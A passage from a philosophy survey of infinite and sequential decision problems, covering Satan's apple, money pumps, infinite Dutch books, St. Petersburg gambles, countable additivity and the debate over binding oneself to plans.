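|---|---|---|
| EverBetter wine | a better wine | no wine at all |
| Trumped | at least one more day's worth of pleasure | eternity in Hell |
| Rouble trouble | nine more roubles | no difference |
| Satan's apple | one more piece | one more piece |

Waiting another day to drink the wine is not a dominant choice, and neither is accepting a deal in Trumped. Someone who will never open the bottle would do better to drink it today, and if Donald expects to accept every later deal, he should refuse this one. Both puzzles depend on overlooking this. Taking later choices into account removes the bad argument for waiting, but it doesn't produce a best day to stop.

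Rouble trouble is an intermediate case. If Donald expects to accept infinitely many later offers, he is wrong to think that accepting this one will make him nine roubles richer, and correcting that forecast removes his reason to accept. But accepting doesn't make him poorer either, so the correction gives him no reason to refuse, and accepting still dominates refusing.

Eve does not make this mistake. Satan's argument holds whatever she does with the other pieces. Even if she knew she would take all of them, she would still get more by taking this one.

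Pollock later concluded that an agent should evaluate plans instead of single actions. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock 2005) argues that actions must often be chosen in groups, but that optimal plans cannot be defined so that rational decision-making aims to find them. Pollock's alternative, "locally global planning", treats decision-making as a process that never terminates and has no precise target. This is a reasonable response to the lack of a best plan, but in the wine case the agent also needs something that will make it open the bottle.

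### Going up forever and arriving at the bottom

All four puzzles contain a series of plans, each better than the one before, whose limit is worse than the plans leading up to it. Some philosophers call this a discontinuity at infinity.

To define the pattern exactly, we need to say when a series of selections approaches another. Selections *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃, … converge to a selection *A* if, for every piece of apple, they all agree with *A* about that piece from some point on. Write *X* < *Y* when the agent prefers *Y* to *X*. The agent's preferences are *transfinitely intransitive* if there are options such that

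*A* < *A*₁ < *A*₂ < *A*₃ < … and *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃, … converge to *A*.

For Eve, *A* is the whole apple and *A*ₙ is the first *n* pieces. She values *A* at −9, *A*₁ at 0.5, *A*₂ at 0.75, *A*₃ at 0.875 and so on. Each *A*ₙ is better than the one before, but the series converges to *A*, the option she likes least. The waiting problem has the same structure, with "wait forever" as *A*.

Eve's case resembles an ordinary violation of transitivity. An agent with the cyclic preferences *A* < *B* < *C* < *A* also keeps moving to options it prefers until it is back where it began. But Eve's preferences contain no finite cycle. Her selections have numerical values, so her preferences are complete and transitive in the usual sense. They resemble a cycle only when we add the limit.

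The pattern can't arise if upper semicontinuity holds, because the limit plan would then be worth at least as much as the value that the sequence of plans approaches. The pattern also requires later stops to be worth more than earlier ones. If stopping at any step were worth 1 and never stopping were worth 0, upper semicontinuity would fail, but the agent would never prefer a later stop to an earlier one.

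### Are money-pump arguments still valid?

Philosophers often argue that cyclic preferences are irrational because they leave an agent open to exploitation. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a classic example. A new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. The professor starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant post, another $20 to exchange that for the associate post, and a final $20 to return to the full professorship, ending up with the original offer and $60 poorer.

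Something similar can happen to Eve. Suppose she has signed up for the whole apple. For a fee of 1, a trader lets her switch to piece 1 alone, which improves her position by 9.5. The trader then lets her add pieces 2, 3, 4 and so on, charging half the value of each. If the trades come faster and faster, they can all take place within an hour. Each trade is worth more to Eve than its fee, but at the end she is signed up for the whole apple again and has paid 1 + 1/4 = 1.25.

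If exploitation shows that the professor's preferences are irrational, it seems to show the same about Eve's. But wanting most to stay in the Garden, and secondarily to have more apple, is not obviously irrational. Some philosophers conclude that, unless binding or a better account of deliberation can protect agents like Eve, a money pump does not prove that its victim's preferences are irrational.

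Gustafsson's defence is that rational agents look ahead. Even the professor could escape the dean's scheme by foreseeing the third trade, so Gustafsson relies on more careful finite pumps that also work against agents with foresight. On this view, the infinite pumps work only against agents who lack foresight.

An agent is offered an endless series of trades, each worth an extra $1. Refusing a trade ends the series, and the agent keeps its winnings. If it accepts every trade, it has to return the winnings and pay a further $1. If rationality required the agent to accept every trade, it could predict at the first trade that it would accept all the later ones. Accepting the first trade would then lead to a loss of $1, and refusing would cost nothing, so the agent should refuse, which contradicts the assumption.

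Gustafsson also argues that accepting every trade isn't even permissible. The argument uses a more cautious form of backward induction, which forbids an action if one of its rationally allowed outcomes is worse than every rationally allowed outcome of some alternative. If the agent is allowed to accept all the later trades, then accepting the first trade might lose $1, while refusing it loses nothing, so the agent may not accept it.

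The proof doesn't show where to stop. Stopping at the first opportunity can't be a general rule, because that opportunity might be an offer to pay the exploiter to go away. Gustafsson tentatively suggests keeping what one started with and accepting none of the profitable trades, because any later stopping point is arbitrary and an agent that reached it would see no reason to stop there. This gives up a sure gain, but so does every other way of stopping. Gustafsson therefore treats only exploitation, or paying for something one could have kept for free, as a sign of irrationality. Missing out on a larger gain can't be such a sign, since it happens to everyone who has no best option.

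Foresight also protects Eve from the trader. If she expects to accept all the later trades, the first one starts a series that will cost her 1.25 and change nothing, so she should refuse it. But Satan doesn't need that first trade to exploit her. Suppose Eve begins with nothing, and Satan pays her 1/2ⁿ dollars for accepting offer *n* but fines her $10 if she accepts infinitely many. Refusing one offer doesn't end the others. If Eve accepts everything, she ends up $9 worse off than if she had walked away, which is exploitation by Gustafsson's definition.

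Gustafsson's proof doesn't carry over to this case. Suppose again that rationality requires Eve to accept every offer, so at offer 1 she predicts that she will accept all the rest. Accepting then leaves her with −$9 and refusing with −$9.50, so she should accept, and the assumption leads to no contradiction. Gustafsson's argument resolves puzzles like EverBetter wine, in which refusing to wait any longer ends the problem, but not Satan's apple.

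A defender of money pumps can still limit the arguments to finite series of trades. The limit isn't arbitrary, because the step that fails for Eve is the one that needs a best option. Her loss also differs from the professor's. Satan's offers would work on anyone who prefers more money to less and decides each offer by dominance, so falling for them can't reveal a defect specific to one person's preferences, whereas the dean's scheme works only on people with cyclic preferences. But a defender who replies this way must accept that exploitability alone no longer proves irrationality, and has to add that the agent could have followed a best plan.

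### When no sequence of choices is right throughout

Eve can make the dominant choice about every piece, however bad the result. In 2011, the philosopher Andrew Bacon published a paradox in which an agent can respond rationally to any one of infinitely many problems but not to all of them.

The following example has this structure. At 1 minute past noon, 1/2 minute past, 1/3 minute past and so on, an agent receives an offer to press a button. As in the earlier example with these clock times, there is no first offer. The correct response is to press if the agent has never pressed before, and otherwise not to press. The agent remembers everything it has done, and earns 1/2ⁿ for responding correctly at 1/*n* minute past noon.

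At any single offer, the agent knows the right response and is free to make it. But it can't be right every time, for much the same reason that the plan in the earlier example had no outcome. If it presses and is right to, it was wrong not to press at the offer just before, and if it never presses, it is wrong every time.

The rewards add up to 1, and the agent can earn as close to 1 as it likes. If it presses at every offer up to and including the one at 1/100 of a minute past noon, and never afterwards, all those presses are mistakes, but its last 99 responses are correct. It loses only 1/2⁹⁹. It would lose less by stopping earlier, but there is no earliest time to stop. As the stopping time gets earlier, these plans converge to never pressing, which earns nothing.

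A rule such as "respond correctly to each offer" is therefore ambiguous when there are infinitely many offers, because it could apply to each choice separately or to the whole sequence. The agent can follow it at any single offer we pick, but not at all of them together.

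## Does the reduction survive chance and unbounded utility?

Eve faces infinitely many choices but no chance events. An agent with only one or two choices may still face infinitely many possible states of the world, because a single chance node can have infinitely many branches. For example, if someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, the first tails could come on any toss.

The proof that the two forms agree in finite trees relied on writing a plan's expected utility as a weighted sum, *P*(*A*₁)*V*₁ + *P*(*A*₂)*V*₂ + …. This sum is finite and doesn't depend on the order of its terms if there are finitely many branches, or if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. With infinitely many branches and unbounded utility, the sum can be infinite or depend on the order.

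### Favourable bets that lose for certain

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Vann McGee constructed one against expected-utility maximisers in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), and Arntzenius and colleagues retell it as "Trouble in St. Petersburg". A stranger, Ivan, will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Bill, who values every extra dollar equally, may take any of the bets in the following infinite list.

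| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 |
| 2 | $4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $9 if it is on toss 2 |
| 3 | $10 if the first tails is on toss 2 | $21 if it is on toss 3 |
| 4 | $22 if the first tails is on toss 3 | $45 if it is on toss 4 |

In all other cases, no money changes hands. Bet 3 has an expected gain of 21 × 1/8 − 10 × 1/4 = 1/8. The expected gain is 3/2 for bet 1 and 1/2ⁿ for every later bet *n*, so the first *N* bets together have an expected gain of 2 − 1/2ᴺ, which approaches $2 as *N* grows.

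But if Bill takes all the bets, he loses $1 however the coin lands. If the first tails comes on toss 3, for example, he wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4. Each possible loss is $1 more than the prize it cancels, so he loses $1 whenever the first tails comes. If the coin never lands tails, he loses $1 on bet 1.

Suppose Bill has taken the first *N* bets. He has a 1/2ᴺ chance of winning 3 × 2ᴺ − 3 dollars, which adds almost $3 to his expected gain however large *N* is. The next bet replaces this prize with one about twice as large and half as likely. Since every prize is replaced in this way, none is left once Bill has taken every bet. The plan "always wait" fails in a similar way, because the agent could collect a value of 1 at any time but never does.

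The error also shows up as a difference between two ways of adding. The table below multiplies each payoff by its probability.

| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Total for the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1.5 | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −2 | 2.25 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −2.5 | 2.625 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −2.75 | 2.8125 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −2.875 | 0.03125, with its prize on toss 5 |
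| Total for the toss | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.0625 | |

The bet totals sum to 2, but the toss totals sum to −1. In a finite table, the two sums would be equal. Bill adds by bet because he judges one bet at a time. Adding by toss gives the value of the whole package, because the toss determines what he ends up with.

Some packages have no expected value. If Bill takes only the odd-numbered bets and adds the terms in the order of the tosses, his running total is 1.5, −1, 1.625, −1.25 and so on, and it never converges. Among the packages that do have an expected value, none is best, because Bill can improve any finite set of bets by adding another.

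### A loss in two steps

Ivan needs infinitely many bets, but two exchanges can be enough. In "Two tickets to paradise", also from Arntzenius and colleagues, Bill owns a lottery ticket, *A*, that will pay $1, $2, $4, $8 or some higher power of two, with probabilities 1/8, 7/32, 21/128, 63/512 and so on, falling by a quarter at each step after the second. Because the prizes double, the terms in the expected value keep growing and their sum is infinite, even though the ticket always pays a finite amount.

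The value of a second ticket, *B*, depends on what *A* is worth. If *A* is worth $1, *B* is worth $2. Otherwise, *B* is worth twice as much as *A* with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. If *A* is worth $8, the expected value of *B* is 3/7 × 16 + 4/7 × 4, or about $9.14. Whatever *A* is worth, the expected value of *B* is at least a seventh higher, so Bill pays one cent to exchange *A* for *B*.

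But the probabilities are symmetrical between *A* and *B*. Given any value of *B* above $1, *A* is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. Bill therefore pays another cent to exchange *B* for *A*. He has his original ticket back but has lost two cents.

Bill could avoid this loss by refusing to compare tickets case by case before he knows either value. He can't use this defence in another version, where he learns the value of *A* and chooses whether to exchange, then forgets that value, learns the value of *B* and chooses again. Both times, paying a cent to exchange raises his expected gain, and all the expected values he compares are finite.

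In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) give an example without any forgetting. Lin owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game, which pays $2ⁿ if a coin first lands heads on toss *n*. Its expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so she values it above any finite sum. Someone offers her $100 and a ticket for another St. Petersburg game, played with a different coin, in exchange for hers. The trip to make the exchange costs $50. She would end up with an equally good ticket and $50 more, so she goes.

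On arrival, Lin learns that the other ticket turned out to be worth $16. She values her own ticket above $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket was worth, since its value was bound to be finite, so staying at home dominates her plan.

A sophisticated chooser would foresee this and stay at home, but would still lose money in a second version. In this version, the other person will visit Lin, tell her what her ticket has turned out to be worth, and offer to replace it with a fresh one for $100. Whatever Lin learned, she would pay. At the start, she would rather keep her ticket and lose $50 than have a fresh ticket and lose $100, so she pays $50 to prevent the visit. She would have been better off accepting the visit and keeping her ticket.

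The game-show contestant also paid to remove a later choice, but because of preferences that violated independence. Lin's preferences satisfy independence for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, and her problem has only two steps. So when expected utilities are infinite, the reduction can fail even without an endless horizon.

In a finite tree, improving a plan on every branch improves the whole plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* calls the corresponding principle conglomerability of expected utility: if one option has a higher expected utility than another given every possible outcome of some event, it has a higher expected utility overall. This principle can fail for two tickets of infinite expected value, because one can have a higher expected utility than the other given every outcome but not overall.

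### Countable additivity and conglomerability

The same split can occur with small stakes if the probabilities are finitely additive but not countably additive. Probabilities are countably additive if, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finite lists.

Suppose God picks one of infinitely many planets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each is equally likely. If every planet had the same positive probability, enough of them together would have a probability above 1. If each has probability 0, the sum is 0, although God is certain to pick one. A fair choice among the planets therefore violates countable additivity. As the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* explains, a common solution, following Bruno de Finetti, is to require only finite additivity. Each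 planet can then have probability 0 while the even-numbered planets together have probability 1/2.

Arntzenius and colleagues imagine the archangel Gabriel reasoning about this lottery, except that he gives each planet an infinitesimal probability instead of 0. Satan offers him a bet on every planet. On bet *n*, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet *n* and otherwise receives 1/2ⁿ dollars. Each bet seems favourable, because the chance of losing it is negligible. But if Gabriel accepts them all, he is certain to lose $2 on one bet and win less than $1 in total on the others.

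Gabriel can also lose in two steps. Sort the planets into the groups {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, each with one odd number and two even ones. At the start, Gabriel gives an odd-numbered planet a probability of 1/2. Once he learns which group God's planet is in, that probability becomes 1/3, whichever group it is. Suppose he can bet once before learning the group and once afterwards:

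| | Odd | Even | Expected gain when he bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| first bet | +$6 | −$5 | $0.50 |
| second bet | −$7 | +$4 | $0.33 |
| both | −$1 | −$1 | |

If Gabriel chooses a whole plan at the start, he should accept the first bet and refuse the second, because at that point the second has an expected value of −$1.50. He should accept both if he decides step by step. The horizon is short and the stakes are small, so the disagreement can't be due to a long horizon or large stakes.

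Gabriel's probabilities are not conglomerable. Probabilities are conglomerable if, however the possibilities are divided into non-overlapping cases, the overall probability of an event lies within the range of its probabilities given each case. For example, someone who expects sun if tomorrow is cold, and also expects sun if it isn't, should expect sun.

Countable additivity guarantees this when the cases can be listed, but not always when there are too many to list. Suppose a dart lands at random on a square board with a vertical strip that covers 1% of it. Each vertical line in the strip can be paired with a different point outside it, leaving no outside point unpaired. If you learn which pair the dart hit, you know that it landed either somewhere on a particular line or on one particular point, and the line seems far more likely. Whichever pair it hit, the probability that the dart is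 in the strip rises from 1% to almost 100%.

### Bounding utility

If utility has an upper and a lower limit, prizes can't keep doubling in value, and neither Ivan's bets nor the ticket exchanges work. But limits on utility have implausible consequences. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, adapts an argument that McGee made about how long a happy life lasts, and applies it to the number of happy lives instead. Suppose that beyond some large number *n*, more happy lives add almost no utility. Then compare two gambles:

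| | If a fair coin lands heads | If it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | one happy person exists and gets a chocolate bar | 100*n* people are born, but only *n* survive infancy |
| No chocolate | the same person exists without the bar | all 100*n* people live happy lives |

For a large enough *n*, saving the other 99*n* people adds less utility than the chocolate bar, so the first gamble has higher expected utility. Goodsell finds this ridiculous. A defender of bounded utility has to say that saving lives becomes trivial once enough other people are safe.

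Bounding each person's utility doesn't protect a group either. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that Ivan could divide his bets among infinitely many people, so that each risks only $1. Each person would then have a favourable bet, but the group would still lose $1.

Another option is to allow unlimited utilities but rule out gambles like Lin's. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1965 that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that the prizes don't have to be guaranteed, because the expected value is still infinite if the chance of receiving a prize shrinks slowly enough as the prize grows.

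Russell and Isaacs look for a condition weaker than a numerical limit. They start from the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which extends one of Savage's principles. Suppose a question has finitely or countably many possible answers, each with positive probability. If *B* is at least as good as *A* given every answer, and better given some answer, then *B* is better overall. Lin violates this principle because once she knows what either ticket is worth, she prefers the other one.

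For gambles with known probabilities, Russell and Isaacs show that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies the corresponding principle exactly when it meets two conditions. It must satisfy independence in finite cases, and it must not contain an endless series of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline. These conditions allow some infinite differences in value. For example, a child might prefer any chance of going to the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park.

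The condition still excludes preferences that seem reasonable. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man, Methuselah, who thinks that for any probability above zero, there is a number of extra years large enough that this chance of getting them is better than a sure dollar. If no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, Russell and Isaacs's condition rules his preferences out. Russell and Isaacs also find his preferences reasonable, and admit they aren't sure what to think.

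### Requiring countable additivity

Requiring countable additivity protects Gabriel from both of Satan's schemes by ruling out the fair lottery. De Finetti thought this was the wrong result. Howson says in *Beyond Finite Additivity* that a much weaker rule would block a strongly paradoxical consequence of dropping countable additivity, but would also prohibit the lottery.

McGee's example poses a problem for the usual argument for countable additivity, which treats Gabriel's losses as proof of irrationality, because Ivan's bets exploit Bill, whose probabilities are countably additive. *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* (Lopez-Wild 2026) responds by restricting which infinite sets of bets count as proof of irrationality. By a theorem of the statistician David Freedman, a set of bets whose running total always stays within fixed limits can exploit only agents whose probabilities violate countable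 additivity. Satan's bets meet this condition, since Gabriel's running total always stays between −$2 and $1, while the prizes in Ivan's bets grow without limit. Gabriel could therefore have avoided the loss by having countably additive probabilities, but Bill's probabilities already were countably additive.

The repaired argument still assumes that an agent who finds every bet in such a set acceptable must accept them all together. Someone who wants to keep the fair lottery can reject that assumption. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, argues that a slightly more general account of Dutch books allows the lottery.

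Countable additivity doesn't rule out the dartboard case either. To do that, we would have to say that an agent need not have probabilities conditional on events of probability zero. Arntzenius and colleagues think this gives up too much, because an agent can learn that such an event has happened and then needs some way to update its beliefs.

### Changing the rules for infinite gambles

*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) allows unbounded utility and keeps most of the standard theory. The ranking is complete, satisfies independence for mixtures of two gambles, and follows expected utility for gambles with finitely many outcomes. It also respects stochastic dominance, which means that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to beat each outcome and more likely to beat some outcome. Goodsell gives up the assumption that every gamble is exactly as good as some possible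 outcome, and proves that the remaining principles are consistent.

Adding symmetry principles lets the theory evaluate gambles that have no expected value. Suppose gamble *G* pays −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, so the running total never settles. But *G* is the same as an even chance of −2 or of *G* with every payoff multiplied by −2. If *G* were better than −1/2, the multiplied gamble would be worse than 1, because changing the sign reverses the ranking. *G* would then be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2, contradicting the assumption. Assuming that *G* is worse than −1/2 also leads to a contradiction, so *G* is exactly as good as −1/2.

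Lin still faces her losses, however. A St. Petersburg ticket with an extra $50 stochastically dominates one without it, yet once Lin knows what the first ticket pays, she will prefer the second. Replacing expected utility with another theory would not automatically help. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that plausible dominance principles conflict with "reckless" theories in general, which let a tiny chance of a large enough prize outweigh a sure gain.

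*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes stochastic dominance as a general decision theory in place of expected utility. Tarsney argues that, with enough background uncertainty about how good one's options are, stochastic dominance reproduces most of the plausible recommendations of expected utility and avoids most of the paradoxes. Without that uncertainty, it leaves many ordinary choices undecided.

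Even stochastic dominance is open to question, because it treats gambles with the same chances of the same prizes as equally good. For example, three tickets might depend on repeated tosses of one coin. *X* is an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket, *Y* is the same except that heads and tails swap roles on the first toss, and *Z* ignores the first toss and starts from the second. All three offer the same chances of the same prizes. But one of *X* and *Y* always pays $2 and the other always pays twice as much as *Z*, so together they pay $2 more than two copies of *Z*. An agent that judged each exchange separately could accept *Z* for *X* and *Z* for *Y* as even trades, and lose $2 for certain.

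Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that unbounded payoffs cause difficulties even when probabilities are countably additive. According to Goodsell, they argue that actions with the same probabilities of the same outcomes can differ in how choiceworthy they are. This would block the exchanges, but an agent would then have to prefer one ticket to another even though both offer the same chances of the same prizes.

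### Denying that the bets show irrationality

Arntzenius and colleagues keep both unbounded utility and the fair lottery. They hold that an infinite Dutch book proves nothing, because an agent who finds each bet favourable isn't committed to accepting all of them together. If Bill chooses all his bets at once, he should take some finite number of Ivan's, and the more the better. The same applies to Gabriel and Satan's bets.

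They acknowledge that this has strange consequences. Gabriel can change his beliefs by choosing what to ask. If he sorts the planets into groups of five with one odd number in each, and asks God which group contains the chosen planet, he is certain to end up with a probability of 1/5 that its number is odd. Other groupings lead to other probabilities. Bill can likewise decide which of the two tickets he will prefer by choosing which one to look at.

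The response is also less convincing for the two-step cases. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that an agent who loses in this way is rational at each step and loses only because it can't bind itself. Russell and Isaacs object that this defence has nothing to do with infinity. It would equally excuse the game-show contestant, so anyone who uses dominated plans to argue for independence in finite cases can't dismiss them in Lin's. They add that Bill can't be blamed merely for choosing a package of Ivan's bets that could be improved, since every package is worse than some other. Lin, however, could have stayed at home, and no available plan dominates staying at home.

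Requiring bounded utility or countable additivity would not help Eve with Satan's apple, because her total utility always lies between −10 and 1 and her problem involves no chance.

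## What should an agent do if it cannot bind itself to a plan?

If Eve chooses all her pieces of apple at once, taking a million is a good choice, even though taking a million and one would be slightly better. The problem changes if Satan offers the pieces one at a time. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010), Satan makes the offers at ever shorter intervals, so that they all come within two minutes.

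Eve knows all this beforehand, and her preferences among the complete selections are the same at every offer as they were at the start, unlike those of the person who planned to have ice cream and then wanted cake, or the hyperbolic discounter who gave up the larger payment.

### When Eve should take the next piece

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that what Eve should do depends on whether she can bind herself and on how she expects one choice to affect her later ones.

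Suppose first that she can bind herself. Before piece 1, she can commit irrevocably to taking the first million pieces and no others, which leaves her no further decisions. Her options are the same as when she chooses all her pieces at once, so she has many good plans but no best one.

If she can't bind herself, her choice about piece 1 may still influence what she does later. Suppose she is confident that taking it would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest. She is then choosing between −9 and 0, so she should refuse. She should also refuse if taking piece 1 would raise her probability of taking infinitely many pieces by more than 1/20 and change nothing else, because the increase in the expected penalty would exceed the 1/2 the piece is worth. Satan's argument holds her other choices fixed, so it leaves out this influence.

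Now suppose Eve is sure, at every offer, that her present choice has no influence on later ones. Satan's dominance argument then applies to every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece, even though she will lose the Garden. She can't compare whole selections and reject the one containing every piece, as she could when she chose all her pieces at once, because she now chooses only whether to take the next piece.

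Making a plan doesn't help an agent that can't bind itself to it. Suppose Eve resolves at the start to take a million pieces and then stop. When Satan offers piece 1,000,001, she can still change her mind, and taking one more piece would give her slightly more apple without making her any more likely to take infinitely many. She has the same reason to break her plan at every later offer.

Arntzenius and colleagues' second thesis is therefore that rational agents who can't bind themselves may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Philosophers already knew that binding helps people who expect their values to change, as Ulysses did when he sailed towards the Sirens. Eve would benefit from it even though her values stay the same.

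### Advisors in separate cubicles

To make this conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite row of advisors. Each sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one piece, at the same time as all the others. They all want only what is best for Eve.

Advisor 37 knows that no other advisor's decision depends on what happens in cubicle 37. We can even imagine that the others have already decided. Whatever they chose, taking piece 37 gives Eve more apple. Every other advisor can reason the same way, so Eve loses the Garden even though no advisor has made a mistake.

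In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow calls this kind of outcome an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons" when it happens to one person. In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, people who each act rationally ruin something they share. Like Jaffray, Gallow compares a person's selves at different times to separate agents, but assumes that these selves can't coordinate their choices.

The comparison is less convincing for someone who remembers making a plan. Advisor 37 has never made an agreement with advisor 38, but Eve can remember at one offer what she resolved at an earlier one. In the case without influence, we assume that this memory has no effect on what she does. Most people's plans have some effect on what they later do, so the case in which one choice influences others is closer to ordinary life. Eve's plan, however, would need to have a large effect on her later choices.

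### How reliable a plan has to be

The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that even a tiny chance of lapsing can defeat Eve's plan. Suppose that after a million pieces, she has an independent one in ten million chance of taking each further piece despite her resolution. She then has about a 37% chance of getting through the next ten million offers without a lapse, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through the next hundred million. Over infinitely many offers, she will lapse infinitely often with probability 1, and so lose the Garden.

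Eve therefore needs a resolve that strengthens quickly enough as the offers continue. If her chance of lapsing starts at one in ten million and halves with each offer, the expected number of lapses is two in ten million, and with probability 1 she lapses only finitely often. Independent lapses are ruinous exactly when their probabilities add up to infinity. The same applies if she hopes that refusing piece 1 will lead her to refuse all the others.

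Like Eve, Fred is a character from Arntzenius and colleagues. He plays Ray's game with different labels. He says "0" or "1" at every step, and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. He is indifferent at each step, always says "0" and wins nothing.

Arntzenius and colleagues think we can't tell whether Fred was irrational until we know what he could have done at the start. If he could have formed an intention to say "1" every time, and doing so would have made him more likely to win, he was irrational not to. If he couldn't form such an intention, or formed it and had bad luck, he made no irrational decision.

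An intention is more useful to Fred than to Eve. He loses nothing by keeping it, since saying "1" is always at least as good as saying "0", whereas Eve gives up some apple whenever she keeps her resolution to stop. Fred also benefits from Dreier's point, because if he has an independent one in ten million chance of saying "1" by mistake each time, he will win with probability 1.

### Does the inability to bind excuse the loss?

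Meacham objects to the general principle behind the second thesis. According to this "Binding Principle", a bad result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves never counts against a decision theory.

Binding here must mean having extra options, such as one at the first offer that leads straight to the outcome of taking a million pieces. Having the willpower to carry out plans isn't enough because, as Meacham argues, an agent that always follows standard decision theory can carry out only plans whose every step the theory allows, and it would have taken those steps without willpower.

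The principle would change the outcome of other disputes. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs it, and recommends taking only the closed box. Agents who follow evidential decision theory usually end up richer, which seems to count in its favour.

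Causal decision theorists reply that evidential decision theorists do worse elsewhere. In an example that Arntzenius published in 2008, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. The agent has to bet on every game:

| Bet | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. A winning bet pays $2 on the Red Sox and $1 on the Yankees, while a losing bet costs $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. An evidential decision theorist therefore bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor says, and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

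An evidential decision theorist who could bind themselves before hearing the predictions would commit to betting on the Yankees. The Binding Principle therefore implies that their loss doesn't count against their theory. But binding may not help a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor could have made its prediction before the agent was born. So the Binding Principle, which can be used to defend causal decision theory in Eve's case, undermines Arntzenius's own argument for that theory.

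The Binding Principle also excuses some odd behaviour. Meacham describes a man who believes that Death has reliably predicted whether he will be in Aleppo or Damascus, and is waiting for him there. He is in the desert between the cities, an hour from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still there. Whenever he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting in it, so according to causal decision theory he should turn back. He wanders around for four hours, tired and thirsty, before going to the nearest city. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city and walk straight there, so under the Binding Principle his wandering would not count against the theory.

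Meacham's main objection to the principle is that an agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't justify what a theory recommends to an agent that can't. Meacham does accept the narrower defence that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But this defence doesn't apply to Eve's case, because some theories don't require her to take every piece.

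One of these is "cohesive decision theory", which Meacham constructs as an example. It ranks complete strategies by expected utility, using the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, and the agent should take whatever action the best strategy prescribes in its present situation. In effect, the agent does what it would have bound itself to do, even if it never made a plan. When no strategy is best, Meacham allows any whose expected utility is close enough to the upper limit.

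As Meacham notes, cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. At piece 1,000,001, she may refuse because stopping after a million pieces is good enough, or accept because stopping after two million is good enough too. The same is true at every later offer, so she could take every piece without violating the theory. Theories like McClennen's do require her to stop if she has committed herself to a stopping point.

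Cohesive decision theory also has drawbacks in other cases. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if they go. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells them to go.

The second thesis has other defences that don't rely on the Binding Principle. Gallow points out that agents who can't bind themselves face predictable losses in some sequential problems, whether they follow causal or evidential decision theory. In one example, a causal decision theorist pays $60 and then takes a box they could have reached for free. Followers of either theory can also add a requirement to keep to one's plans, so the losses don't decide between the two theories. This is a good reply to anyone who uses such losses to favour one theory, but it leaves open whether to add the requirement.

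Bales's *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* also defends causal decision theory against arguments of this kind. One possible defence is that, as with Ivan's bets, every sequence of choices open to Eve is worse than some other, so being worse than another can't by itself make a sequence irrational. But this defence treats stopping after a million pieces, where she misses out on only 1/2^1,000,000, the same as losing the Garden.

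### Could Eve predict her own choices?

Eve might avoid disaster by using what she knows about herself. This is easiest to see if we change the rules so that refusing a piece ends the offers, and she loses the Garden only if she takes every piece. Refusing then does affect what happens later.

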